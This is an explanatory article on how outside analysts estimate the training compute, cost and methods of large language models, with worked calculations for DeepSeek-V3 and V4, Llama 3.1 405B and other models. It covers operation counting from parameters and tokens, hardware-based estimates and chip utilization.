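# Estimating the training compute, cost and methods of AI models from what their developers release

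## What a released model and its paper disclose

Developers rarely publish a full account of how they trained an AI model. Some release the model itself for anyone to download, together with a technical paper. Others sell access over the internet and publish little beyond prices and test scores. Outside analysts use whatever has been released to estimate how much computation went into a model, what that computation cost, and how the developer made the model. Their estimates are cited in histories of the field and in debates about American controls on chip exports to China and about laws that impose duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Nearly all the hard cases involve large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

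### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights, which start out random until training adjusts them. In pre-training, the long first phase, a program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly. It then repeats the process with another batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its V4 models, states that DeepSeek pre-trained the larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million tokens. That works out to at least about 350,000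 rounds of adjustment.

After pre-training alone, a model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training is everything done after pre-training to shape the model's behaviour. It usually includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers also use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For V4, DeepSeek made more than ten specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. Distillation is thus an ordinary step within one company's work. Chinese developers have been accused of distilling American models, but it is much harder to establish from outside whose model served as the teacher.

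Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in one step. *Estimation*, a guide to the procedures of the research institute Epoch AI, counts such a step as two FLOP; counting it as one halves the figure. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is a little under 10^20 FLOP.

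The number of operations a token requires depends on how many of the model's parameters are used to process it. In the simplest design, every token uses every parameter. V4-Pro has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Each layer has 384 such experts, six of which process any given token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. As a result, only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, are active parameters, meaning that they take part in processing any one token. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, so an analyst who used the total by mistake would overestimate training compute by a factor of more than thirty.

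A developer can also describe a training run by the chips it used and how long they ran. Most developers train on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and one GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers an earlier model, gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, or about 54 days around the clock. GPU-hours alone do not determine the number of FLOP, because chips differ in speed and the same chip runs at different speeds in different number formats. The number format sets the precision of the calculations; 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) is faster than 16-bit (BF16) on chips that support both. No chip reaches its advertised peak speed in a real run, because it spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak that training achieves, counting only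 the operations that the model itself requires. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs.

### What an outsider can get

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The weights come with a small configuration file that lists the network's dimensions, which anyone can use to recompute the model's size and check the developer's figure. In DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. Each of the 61 layers has 385 experts, so the experts total 1.55 trillion parameters. The rest of the network accounts for the difference from the 1.6 trillion that DeepSeek states.

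However, the weights contain no record of how they were trained. Two models of the same design have files of the same size even if one was trained on 10 trillion tokens and the other on 30 trillion, and neither file lists the chips used, the training dates or the training texts.

An outsider depends on the developer's technical report for those facts, and disclosure varies even within one company. For V3, DeepSeek published the number of tokens (14.8 trillion), the type and number of chips, the GPU-hours for each phase, and a cost of $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, which was later disputed at length. For V4, it published the parameters, the tokens and many training settings, but the chapters on infrastructure and pre-training give no chip count, GPU-hours or cost. Even the make of the chips is uncertain. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek said it trained the model on Huawei's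 Ascend processors. *DeepSeek V4*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, judged that the model probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs. The technical report describes a test of one piece of software on both makes, but this does not establish which chips trained the model.

Developers of closed models, whose weights stay inside the company, publish less. They usually issue a model card or system card, which mostly covers test results and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a typical description of training data, a "proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material generated by AI models). The EU's AI Act now requires developers to disclose somewhat more, using a standard form. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI had to choose a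 band for the amount of text and chose the highest, "More than 10 trillion tokens". DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro would both fall in that band, though one was trained on more than twice as many tokens as the other. The form is more useful on method, because OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators of synthetic training data and discloses that it also used unnamed third-party models.

Anyone can pay to use a closed model and observe its price, speed and answers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a fast mode at up to twice the speed for twice the price. Prices are weak evidence about a model's size because they include a margin that outsiders don't know. Timing can be better evidence, at least about design. In a September 2026 measurement included in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the wait for the first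 token grew with the square of the input's length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. This suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models handle long texts differently.

Company filings and statements to the press mostly concern the whole firm or a whole data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a total that covers every model and may include the cost of serving customers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. That statement does not include the length of the run, so it is consistent with either ten days or a hundred days of training.

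The table sets out what each kind of material usually offers.

| Material | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Time | Money | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and configuration file | Exact | No | No | No | No | Design of the network; origins only through tests |
| Technical report | Usually, for open models | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | In outline |
| Model card or EU summary | Rarely | At most a range | Rarely | Rarely | No | Broad kinds of data |
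| Paid access: price, speed, answers | Only by inference | No | No | No | Price of use, not of training | Hints |
| Filings and press statements | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes a total | Rarely | Company-wide spending | Rarely |

The number of tokens is available only if the developer states it. Developers even more rarely itemize their data sources. For V4, DeepSeek names only categories, such as web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. Failed runs and experiments are the other major omission. Analysts distinguish the final training run, which produced the released model, from R&D compute, which is all the computation a company uses to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. DeepSeek states that its V3 figures exclude prior research and experiments. The V4 report describes sudden jumps in the error during training, which DeepSeek handled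 by returning to a slightly earlier version of the model and continuing in a slower, more stable mode. DeepSeek calls the added overhead negligible overall but does not say how often this happened, and a compute estimate based on 33 trillion tokens leaves out any repeated work.

Developers' papers can omit large amounts of compute used to choose training settings. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes far more about its training than commercial developers do. To choose a single setting for fine-tuning, the learning rate, which governs how far each adjustment moves the parameters, the team tried four values in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That search took about 37,000 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek reports 5,000 for all of V3's post-training. The models and chips differ, so the comparison is loose, but DeepSeek's figure is clearly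 too small to include a search of that kind.

### Who makes the estimates, and why

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, set the pattern for such estimates in 2018 with *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. They chose to measure compute because, unlike algorithms and data, it is "unusually quantifiable". They counted operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated compute from the chips used and the training time. They checked most estimates with the systems' authors and aimed to be right within a factor of two to three. From about 15 systems, they concluded that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

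*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a slower trend in a larger sample of 123 systems, with a doubling time of about six months from 2010 onwards. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide by Sevilla and colleagues, explains the two methods step by step and advises against counting trial runs, partly because developers seldom report them. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a plain summary of the trends paper, gives the same reason for counting only the final run. Most published figures follow this convention because of what outsiders can measure, and it doesn't imply that experiments are unimportant.

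The dataset behind that paper grew into the database Epoch AI now maintains. It aims to cover models that advanced the state of the art, drew more than 1,000 citations or reached a million monthly users, among other criteria. Its gaps are a fair measure of how little developers disclose. Of the 3,731 models it held as of 24 November 2026, Epoch AI has a parameter count for 64% and a figure for training compute, often itself an estimate, for 38%. It has the type of chip for 32%, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%. It has a cost, which it estimates from hardware and energy prices, for 6%, and utilization for 2%, or 63 models. Epoch AI also labels each record as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or about 30.

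People use these numbers to follow trends. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI found that training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, and traced the growth to more chips (1.7-fold a year), longer runs (1.5-fold) and faster chips (1.4-fold). It left out utilization, which it had for only 22 of the 63 models. The numbers also matter to lawmakers, because some rules apply only above a set amount of training compute. Epoch AI notes that some of these rules use 10^23 FLOP, its own threshold for large-scale models.

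Estimates are also used in the debate over export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.788 million GPU-hours DeepSeek-V3 used on H800 chips with the 30.84 million that Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, used on better chips to reach comparable or worse performance. It concludes that such controls cannot completely stop a targeted country from building models near the frontier. The paper acknowledges doubts about DeepSeek's numbers. V3's figure also covers only its official training, so the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours does not show how many chips a company needs to develop a model like V3.

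### Compute, cost and method are separate inferences

Much of the confusion in public disputes over training compute, cost and methods comes from treating a finding about one as a finding about the others. Compute can be estimated from an operation count, which requires the number of parameters and training tokens, or from hardware, which requires the number of chips, training time, peak speed and utilization. If neither is possible, an analyst can still attempt a benchmark estimate by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Estimating cost also requires a price and a decision about which runs to include. Evidence of methods, meaning the data and procedures the developer used, comes from documents, the weights and the model's behaviour.

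Outsiders can often estimate one aspect of a model's training better than another. V4-Pro's pre-training compute is fairly easy to work out because its active parameters and tokens are public, but its cost is not, because nobody outside its developer knows for certain what chips it ran on or for how long. V3's GPU-hours are published, yet people still disagree about what the model cost to develop. GPT-6 Astra's compute is hard to estimate because outsiders have no parameter count and only a lower bound on tokens, but something is known about its methods, because OpenAI has stated in a legal filing which of its earlier models generated training data. Even an exact figure for V3's compute would not show whether any of its 14.8 trillion training tokens came from an American model.

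## Counting operations from parameters and tokens

If a developer has published a model's size and the number of tokens it trained on, estimating training compute takes one multiplication:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a study of the emissions from training open models, traces this rule to OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws. The rule gives compute in FLOP, and the six is the number of operations each parameter requires per training token.

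### Where the six comes from

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables. A layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. To get each output, the chip multiplies every input by a parameter and adds up the products. In the forward pass, when the model computes its prediction, each parameter therefore accounts for one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. DeepSeek counts the same way in *DeepSeek-V4*, where it puts one expert's work on one token at 6hd FLOP, h and d being the dimensions of the expert's three tables. Three tables of that size hold 3hd parameters, which makes 2 FLOP each. (The six in DeepSeek's formula is a coincidence, since it covers only the forward pass.)

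In the backward pass, the training program traces the error back through the layers, using each parameter in two calculations. It multiplies the error signal at the output by the input that the parameter received, which shows how the parameter should change, and adds the result to a running total for the batch. It also multiplies the error signal by the parameter and adds the product to the error signal for the previous layer, which it uses to adjust that layer's parameters. These two multiplications and two additions add 4 FLOP to the forward pass's 2, for a total of 6.

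Epoch AI lists several exceptions. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass an error signal to, so its backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass. Converting tokens into numbers requires no arithmetic, because the program looks up a row in a table. With very small batches, updating the parameters adds noticeable work, and the backward pass can take three times as many operations as the forward pass. Some image networks reuse each parameter at many positions, so Epoch AI counts their connections instead of their parameters. These exceptions matter little for a large language model that trains on tens of millions of tokens at a time.

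Epoch AI prefers this method whenever it has the inputs. Estimating from chips and training time usually requires guessing utilization, which typically ranges from 30% to 50%, so the estimate can vary by a factor of 1.7. Counting operations requires no hardware information, so it works for DeepSeek's V4 models, whose chips and training time are undisclosed. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may make training faster and cheaper but doesn't change the count.

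For a mixture of experts, the rule should use the number of active parameters, because an expert that does not receive a token does no multiplications for it in the forward pass and gets no error signal from it in the backward pass. V4-Pro sends each token to six of the 384 routed experts in a layer (those that take only some tokens). If tokens are spread evenly, each of these experts trains on one token in 64, or about half a trillion of the 33 trillion. Using the total number of parameters would assume that every expert trained on all 33 trillion.

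### Checking V4's size

The experts make up about 1.55 trillion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, as calculated earlier from the dimensions in DeepSeek's report. A user's copy of the configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models, has the same dimensions. Users would soon notice a wrong dimension in the file, because software fails to load a table whose shape doesn't match the one specified.

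Training compute, however, depends on the 49 billion active parameters, and the published dimensions are enough to check that number too. Besides the experts, every token passes through each layer's attention tables, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an output table, which scores each word in the vocabulary. The tables described in the report add up as follows.

| Part of V4-Pro | Parameters stored (billions) | Used in arithmetic for each token (billions) |
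|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,547.4 | 24.2 |
| Shared experts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Routing and links between layers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,573 | 48.9 |

Both totals round to DeepSeek's figures. Attention accounts for about 1% of the stored parameters but 40% of the active ones, so one total can't be reliably inferred from the other. Multiplying the 1.6 trillion stored parameters by 7/385, the fraction of experts each token uses, would give 29 billion active parameters and underestimate compute by two-fifths.

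The smaller V4-Flash has 43 layers with 256 routed experts in each. The same arithmetic gives 284.3 billion parameters stored and 13.3 billion in use, while DeepSeek reports 284 billion and 13 billion.

The size of the download provides a cruder check on the parameter count. DeepSeek's download page for V4-Pro has one file of 1.85 GB and dozens of 13.9 GB each. The first is the right size for a vocabulary table of 129,280 rows by 7,168 columns at two bytes per number. Each of the others is the right size for one layer if each expert parameter takes half a byte. In that case 385 experts fill 12.7 GB, leaving 1.2 GB for attention and the scaling factors that accompany low-precision numbers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a reference page from a chip research firm, confirms that DeepSeek distributes the experts in a 4-bit format and most other parameters in 8-bit. The configuration file for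 the original release names only the 8-bit format. Anyone who relied on it and assumed one byte per parameter would conclude from the download that the model had about half as many parameters as it really does.

DeepSeek replaced this preview in August 2026. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, lists the new release at 1.7 trillion parameters and 893 GB. According to SemiAnalysis, it has the preview's structure plus a module for speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation. The higher parameter total therefore does not indicate a larger pre-training run. However, an operation count based on the preview's technical report excludes any further training that DeepSeek did between April and August.

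### The count for V4

With both inputs in hand, the estimates are:

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7×10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion = 2.5×10^24 FLOP

By this rule, V4-Pro took nearly four times as much compute as V4-Flash and about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Because DeepSeek rounds its figures, V4-Pro's result could be anywhere from 9.5×10^24 to just under 10^25, even without other sources of error.

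Using total parameters would have given 3.2×10^26 for V4-Pro, which is too high by a factor of 33, and 5.5×10^25 for V4-Flash, which is too high by a factor of 22. Because the factors differ, the mistake also distorts comparisons, making it seem that V4-Pro took almost six times as much compute as V4-Flash.

### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission within pre-training is usually attention over long texts. The rule counts only arithmetic that involves parameters, but attention also compares each token with earlier ones, using numbers that the model computes while processing the text. Epoch AI gives the extra compute in the forward pass as 2 × L × (D + N) FLOP per token for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make the comparisons. L is the number of tokens to compare with, and D and N are the lengths of the two lists of numbers involved. V4-Pro has 128 heads per layer,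 and both lists have 512 numbers. If it used ordinary attention, a token with half a million others before it would need about 8×10^12 FLOP for these comparisons across all its layers, about 85 times the 98 billion FLOP that its active parameters require.

V4's design avoids most of that work. About half of its layers merge every four tokens into one entry and compare each new token with at most 1,024 entries, chosen by a small selector. The other layers merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries. All layers also use the most recent 128 tokens directly. Applying Epoch AI's formula to these numbers, and including the selector, gives extra operations equal to 6–7% of the basic count for documents of about 4,000 tokens and 16% for documents of about 64,000. For million-token documents, the figure would be about 110%, so the basic rule would miss more than half of the operations.

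Which of these applies depends on the training texts. DeepSeek's report gives the sequence lengths, which rose in stages from 4,000 tokens to a million, but not how many tokens V4 trained on at each length. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on the first trillion tokens without the selective form of attention, introduced it at the 64,000-token stage, and kept it for the rest of training. Most of the run therefore used long sequences. However, DeepSeek packed several documents into each sequence and prevented tokens from attending to other documents, so a short web page needed little attention compute even inside a long sequence. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro in much the same way. A correction of between 5% and 16% seems plausible for V4-Pro, with the lower end more likely if short web pages dominated the data.

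Another omission is multi-token prediction. V4 learns to predict the token after next as well as the next one, using an extra block at the end of the network. DeepSeek's totals appear to exclude this block, since the other parts of V4-Flash already add up to its stated 284 billion parameters. If the block resembles an ordinary layer and uses the output table a second time, it adds 3–4% to V4-Pro's compute and about 6% to V4-Flash's.

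The rule ignores the computation used to update the parameters, which is greater in V4 than in many models. DeepSeek used an optimizer called Muon, which performs ten rounds of matrix multiplication for most of the parameter matrices before each update. For an expert's matrices, this takes about 150,000 FLOP per parameter, and it is done for every expert, including those that few tokens reached. But this happens only once per batch, and a full batch for V4-Pro holds 94.4 million tokens, so the total is slightly under 1% of the run's compute. DeepSeek duplicates some of this work across groups of chips to save memory, which would raise the share a little.

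Including attention, multi-token prediction and Muon would add roughly 10–20% in total to V4-Pro's count, raising it to about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, above the legally significant threshold of 10^25. Most published figures omit such corrections, and an analyst comparing models should apply them to all or to none.

Repeated passes over the data can matter far more, because the rule uses the number of tokens the model processed, which may be several times the size of the dataset. A developer that trains three times on 10 trillion tokens has processed 30 trillion, so Epoch AI includes the number of passes in the formula. DeepSeek describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens and training runs of 32 and 33 trillion, which is consistent with a single pass, although the collection itself could contain some sources more than once.

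Rolled-back steps probably added little to V4's training compute. Repeating 1,000 full batches would add about 94 billion tokens, or 0.3%. After a rollback, training ran in a more stable mode that was about 20% slower. If that mode had been on for a tenth of the run, it would have added 2% to the training time. The 1,000 batches and the tenth of the run are illustrative assumptions, not DeepSeek's figures.

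Analysts deliberately leave recomputation out of the count. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. DeepSeek repeated only the operations that take less compute. Recomputation doesn't change the arithmetic the model requires, and the usual definition of utilization also excludes it. Including it in an operation count but not in a hardware estimate would make the two differ for reasons unrelated to the training run.

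Post-training is the hardest omission to estimate. DeepSeek describes how it trained V4's specialist models and combined them into one, but gives no token totals to put into the formula. The formula's multiplier of six is also wrong for much of this work. In reinforcement learning and in V4's type of distillation, the model first has to generate the text it learns from, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and a teacher model may then have to process the same text. The estimate of 9.7×10^24 FLOP therefore covers only pre-training. Epoch AI likewise records fine-tuning compute in a separate field.

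The rule also needs care when a developer adapts an existing model by freezing its parameters and training a small add-on. The forward pass still uses the frozen parameters, and the backward pass usually still sends the error signal through them. Training skips only the calculation that would update them. By the reasoning above, each frozen parameter needs about 4 FLOP per token. Wang and colleagues allow only 20–50% of the full 6 FLOP, or 1.2 to 3 FLOP, which looks too low for add-ons spread throughout the network.

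### How far the multiplier can vary

When analysts know little about a model's design, they can vary the multiplier instead of making each correction separately. Wang and colleagues did this for 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, many of which had few details. They used a baseline of 6 and gave a typical range of 5 to 8, depending on how a design divides its work between attention and the other parts of each layer. For models with separate networks for reading and writing text, they used 7. One equation in their appendix allows values up to 12, but they don't explain the wider range there.

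For V4-Pro, multipliers of 5 and 8 give 8.1×10^24 and 1.3×10^25 FLOP. That range is more useful for a large collection of poorly documented models than for V4, whose design is public. Nothing in V4's design suggests a multiplier below 6, and reaching 8 would take a lot of training on very long documents.

Wang and colleagues multiply the result for mixture-of-experts models by 1.5, because chips spend time sending tokens to experts on other chips and waiting for the results. This makes sense for a study of electricity use, since a waiting chip still draws power, but the delays add no operations. Applying the factor to V4-Pro's training compute would therefore inflate the estimate to 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

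Wang and colleagues also tested their method on 292 models for which developers had disclosed emissions. After they removed the most extreme errors, 74% of their estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure and 82% were within a factor of three. The test covers every step from operations to electricity to carbon, and errors in different steps can cancel out, so it is weak evidence about the multiplier, though a badly wrong multiplier would have made these results unlikely.

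### The token count is the weak input

A false token count could change the estimate far more than any of these corrections. The weights confirm V4-Pro's parameter count, but the figure of 33 trillion training tokens comes only from DeepSeek. If the true number were 50 trillion, V4-Pro's total would be 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

Other websites give similar numbers. Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, an independent summary of the model's design, gives 33 trillion, and SemiAnalysis gives "more than 32T". Both figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement is not extra evidence. They differ slightly because DeepSeek's report uses the looser wording in its summary and gives exact figures for the two models in the main text.

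Analysts can sometimes calculate the token count from other training settings. Wang and colleagues multiply the number of training steps by the number of tokens in each step, which they work out from the number of chips, the sequence length and the number of sequences each chip handles. If a developer published all these settings, an analyst could check them against its stated total and might catch a mistake or a careless falsehood, although the settings and the total would both come from the developer. DeepSeek published the maximum batch size for V4 but not the number of steps, so analysts can't make this check.

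Test scores are a poor substitute for a token count. The pre-trained version of V4-Flash outscored that of DeepSeek-V3.2 on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report, even though V4-Flash's operation count is about a quarter lower than that of V3, the model from which V3.2 descends. DeepSeek attributes the higher scores to better data, a better design and improvements in training. An outsider who saw only the scores could have mistaken any of these for more training tokens.

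A lower limit on tokens gives a lower limit on compute. If DeepSeek had disclosed only that V4-Pro was pre-trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, the top band on the EU's form, the rule would have put its pre-training compute at 2.9×10^24 FLOP or more. An upper limit requires other information, such as how much arithmetic the developer's chips could have done in the time available. Outsiders can work that out for V3 but not for V4.

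## Estimating from chips and training time

A chip can do only so much arithmetic per second. If a developer discloses which chips it used and for how long, an analyst can estimate training compute without knowing the model's size or how much text it trained on:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Developers often give the first two terms as a single number, such as GPU-hours. The peak speed comes from the chip maker's specifications, and utilization is usually a guess.

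Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for one of Nvidia's V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that a large company in 2020 would have trained in a 16-bit format, in which the V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, and that utilization was 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

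2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilization the answer would be 1.35×10^22. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, trained it for a week on one V100, but they did not state the precision or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix units. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four. Nvidia's specification sheets can also cause errors, because they include speeds twice as high for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, which ordinary training does not use. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to estimate the hardware and the length of the run from second-hand reports alone, and it allows for an error of a factor of about 30 in either direction.

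### What sets utilization

Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, but it cannot reach that speed even when only multiplying large matrices. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering the data used to train open-weight models, cites a practical maximum of about 794 trillion, or 80% of the peak. The study's training runs, on 128 H100s, averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 56% of the peak.

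Larger runs usually use their chips less efficiently because they divide the model among more chips, which then have to wait for one another. DeepSeek split V3's layers into 16 consecutive groups and put each group on different chips, so some chips were idle at the beginning and end of each batch. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper on the model's hardware, reports that in a 19.9-second training step, chips spent 2.1 seconds idle in this way and 0.3 seconds updating the parameters. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models the performance of training systems, lists further causes of lost speed: slow individual chips, uneven division of work, pauses to save the model, and chips that slow down when they get hot.

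*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its H100s reached 43% of their BF16 peak in a run on 8,192 GPUs, and 38% on 16,384 GPUs with sequences of 131,072 tokens. Both figures are within the usual 30–50%.

Outsiders can calculate utilization when a developer publishes its training speed in tokens per second. Meta stated that its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model processed about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100 chips. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 148 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or about 48% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives a figure of 49.46%.

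Some papers also report a higher percentage that includes recomputation. *GLM-130B* (2022), on a Chinese and English language model, gives 43.3% with recomputation and 32.5% without it. The ratio is almost exactly eight to six, as expected when chips repeat the entire forward pass. Using the higher percentage in the hardware formula would overestimate GLM-130B's compute by a third. For PaLM, which Google trained on 6,144 of its own TPU chips, the figures were 57.8% with recomputation and 46.2% without it.

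Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower utilization because their chips exchange so much data. DeepSeek spread the experts in each of V3's layers over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at every layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this communication would take about as long as the computation.

In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long this communication could take. V3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. Sending that list in 16-bit format to eight experts, in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, means moving about 10^20 bytes. If all of it went over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, the transfers would take more than 11 days. That covers only sending data to the experts in the forward pass. With the return transfers and the backward pass included, communication alone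 could have taken longer than the whole training run, which lasted 55 days.

DeepSeek avoided most of this delay. Its software sends one group of tokens while the chips compute another. It also limits each token to experts on at most four servers, sends the token across the slow network once per server, and passes it on inside the server over links about three times as fast. It sends the outgoing data in 8-bit format, which halves the volume. Up to 20 of the processing units on each chip must handle this communication instead of training arithmetic.

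### Testing DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours

V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens give 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by the 2.664 million H800-hours DeepSeek reports for pre-training gives 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

Whether this speed is plausible depends on the chip. The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules, and it comes either as a PCIe card or as a faster module called SXM. Epoch AI assumed the PCIe card, which peaks at about 1,500 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, and calculated a utilization of 23%. The V3 report does not name the version, but it describes servers in which NVLink and NVSwitch connect eight chips, an arrangement typical of SXM. Zhao and colleagues do name the SXM version, which they describe as similar to the H100 but with weaker 64-bit arithmetic and slower links between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of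 900). Neither limitation changes the peak speed in the formats DeepSeek used, so the H100's peaks apply. Nvidia gives these as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 989 trillion in BF16. V3's utilization is therefore 17% measured against the FP8 peak and 35% against the BF16 peak.

V3's practical ceiling was somewhere between the BF16 and FP8 peaks, because DeepSeek did most of the model's matrix multiplication in FP8 but kept attention, the output table and the expert-selection step in higher precision. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 elements to prevent errors from accumulating.

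Zhao and colleagues report a utilization of 38.94% of the BF16 peak, which is higher than 35% because they count more operations per token. They put V3's training at about 250 billion FLOP per token, for sequences of 4,096 tokens, whereas six times 37 billion is 222 billion. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. They also report 43.73%, using an older convention that counts attention as if each token were compared with later tokens as well as earlier ones.

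| What the count includes | FLOP per token (billions) | FLOP/s per chip (trillions) | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 222 | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Parameters and attention to earlier tokens | 250 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Parameters and attention to all tokens | 280 | 432 | 44% | 22% |

All three rows describe the same chips doing the same work, so an analyst who takes a utilization figure from a paper must also use that paper's peak throughput and its way of counting operations. Putting 43.73% into the hardware formula for V3 gives 4.1×10^24 FLOP, about a quarter more than the basic operation count.

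Someone who knew only V3's chips and GPU-hours would have had to assume the usual utilization of 30–50%. Applying that range to the BF16 peak gives 2.8×10^24 to 4.7×10^24 FLOP, a range that contains the estimate from counting operations. Applying it to the FP8 peak gives 5.7×10^24 to 9.5×10^24 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9. The usual utilization range comes mostly from models trained in 16-bit formats and does not apply to an FP8 mixture-of-experts model.

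The figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours also looks calculated. DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2.664 million. At the speed given in Zhao and colleagues' paper, 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, they would take 2.667 million. DeepSeek probably multiplied its normal training speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours the cluster was occupied. If so, the figure leaves out time lost to broken chips and network faults. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of V3 during training, but such faults could still have interrupted the work.

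### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, was the obvious comparison. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training for it. The model uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is 342 trillion FLOP/s per chip, almost exactly the same as V3.

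Llama 3.1 405B has 10.9 times as many active parameters as V3 and trained on 5% more tokens. Together these account for the whole gap in GPU-hours, so V3's lower total did not come from faster chips or more efficient use of them. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reaction in December 2024 that V3 had used "~11X less compute". GPU-hours are generally a poor measure of compute, but Karpathy's reading holds here because the two runs had the same speed per chip. More surprisingly, FP8 gave V3 no advantage over Llama, which was trained in BF16. Communication between experts and the H800's slower links probably cancelled most of the gain.

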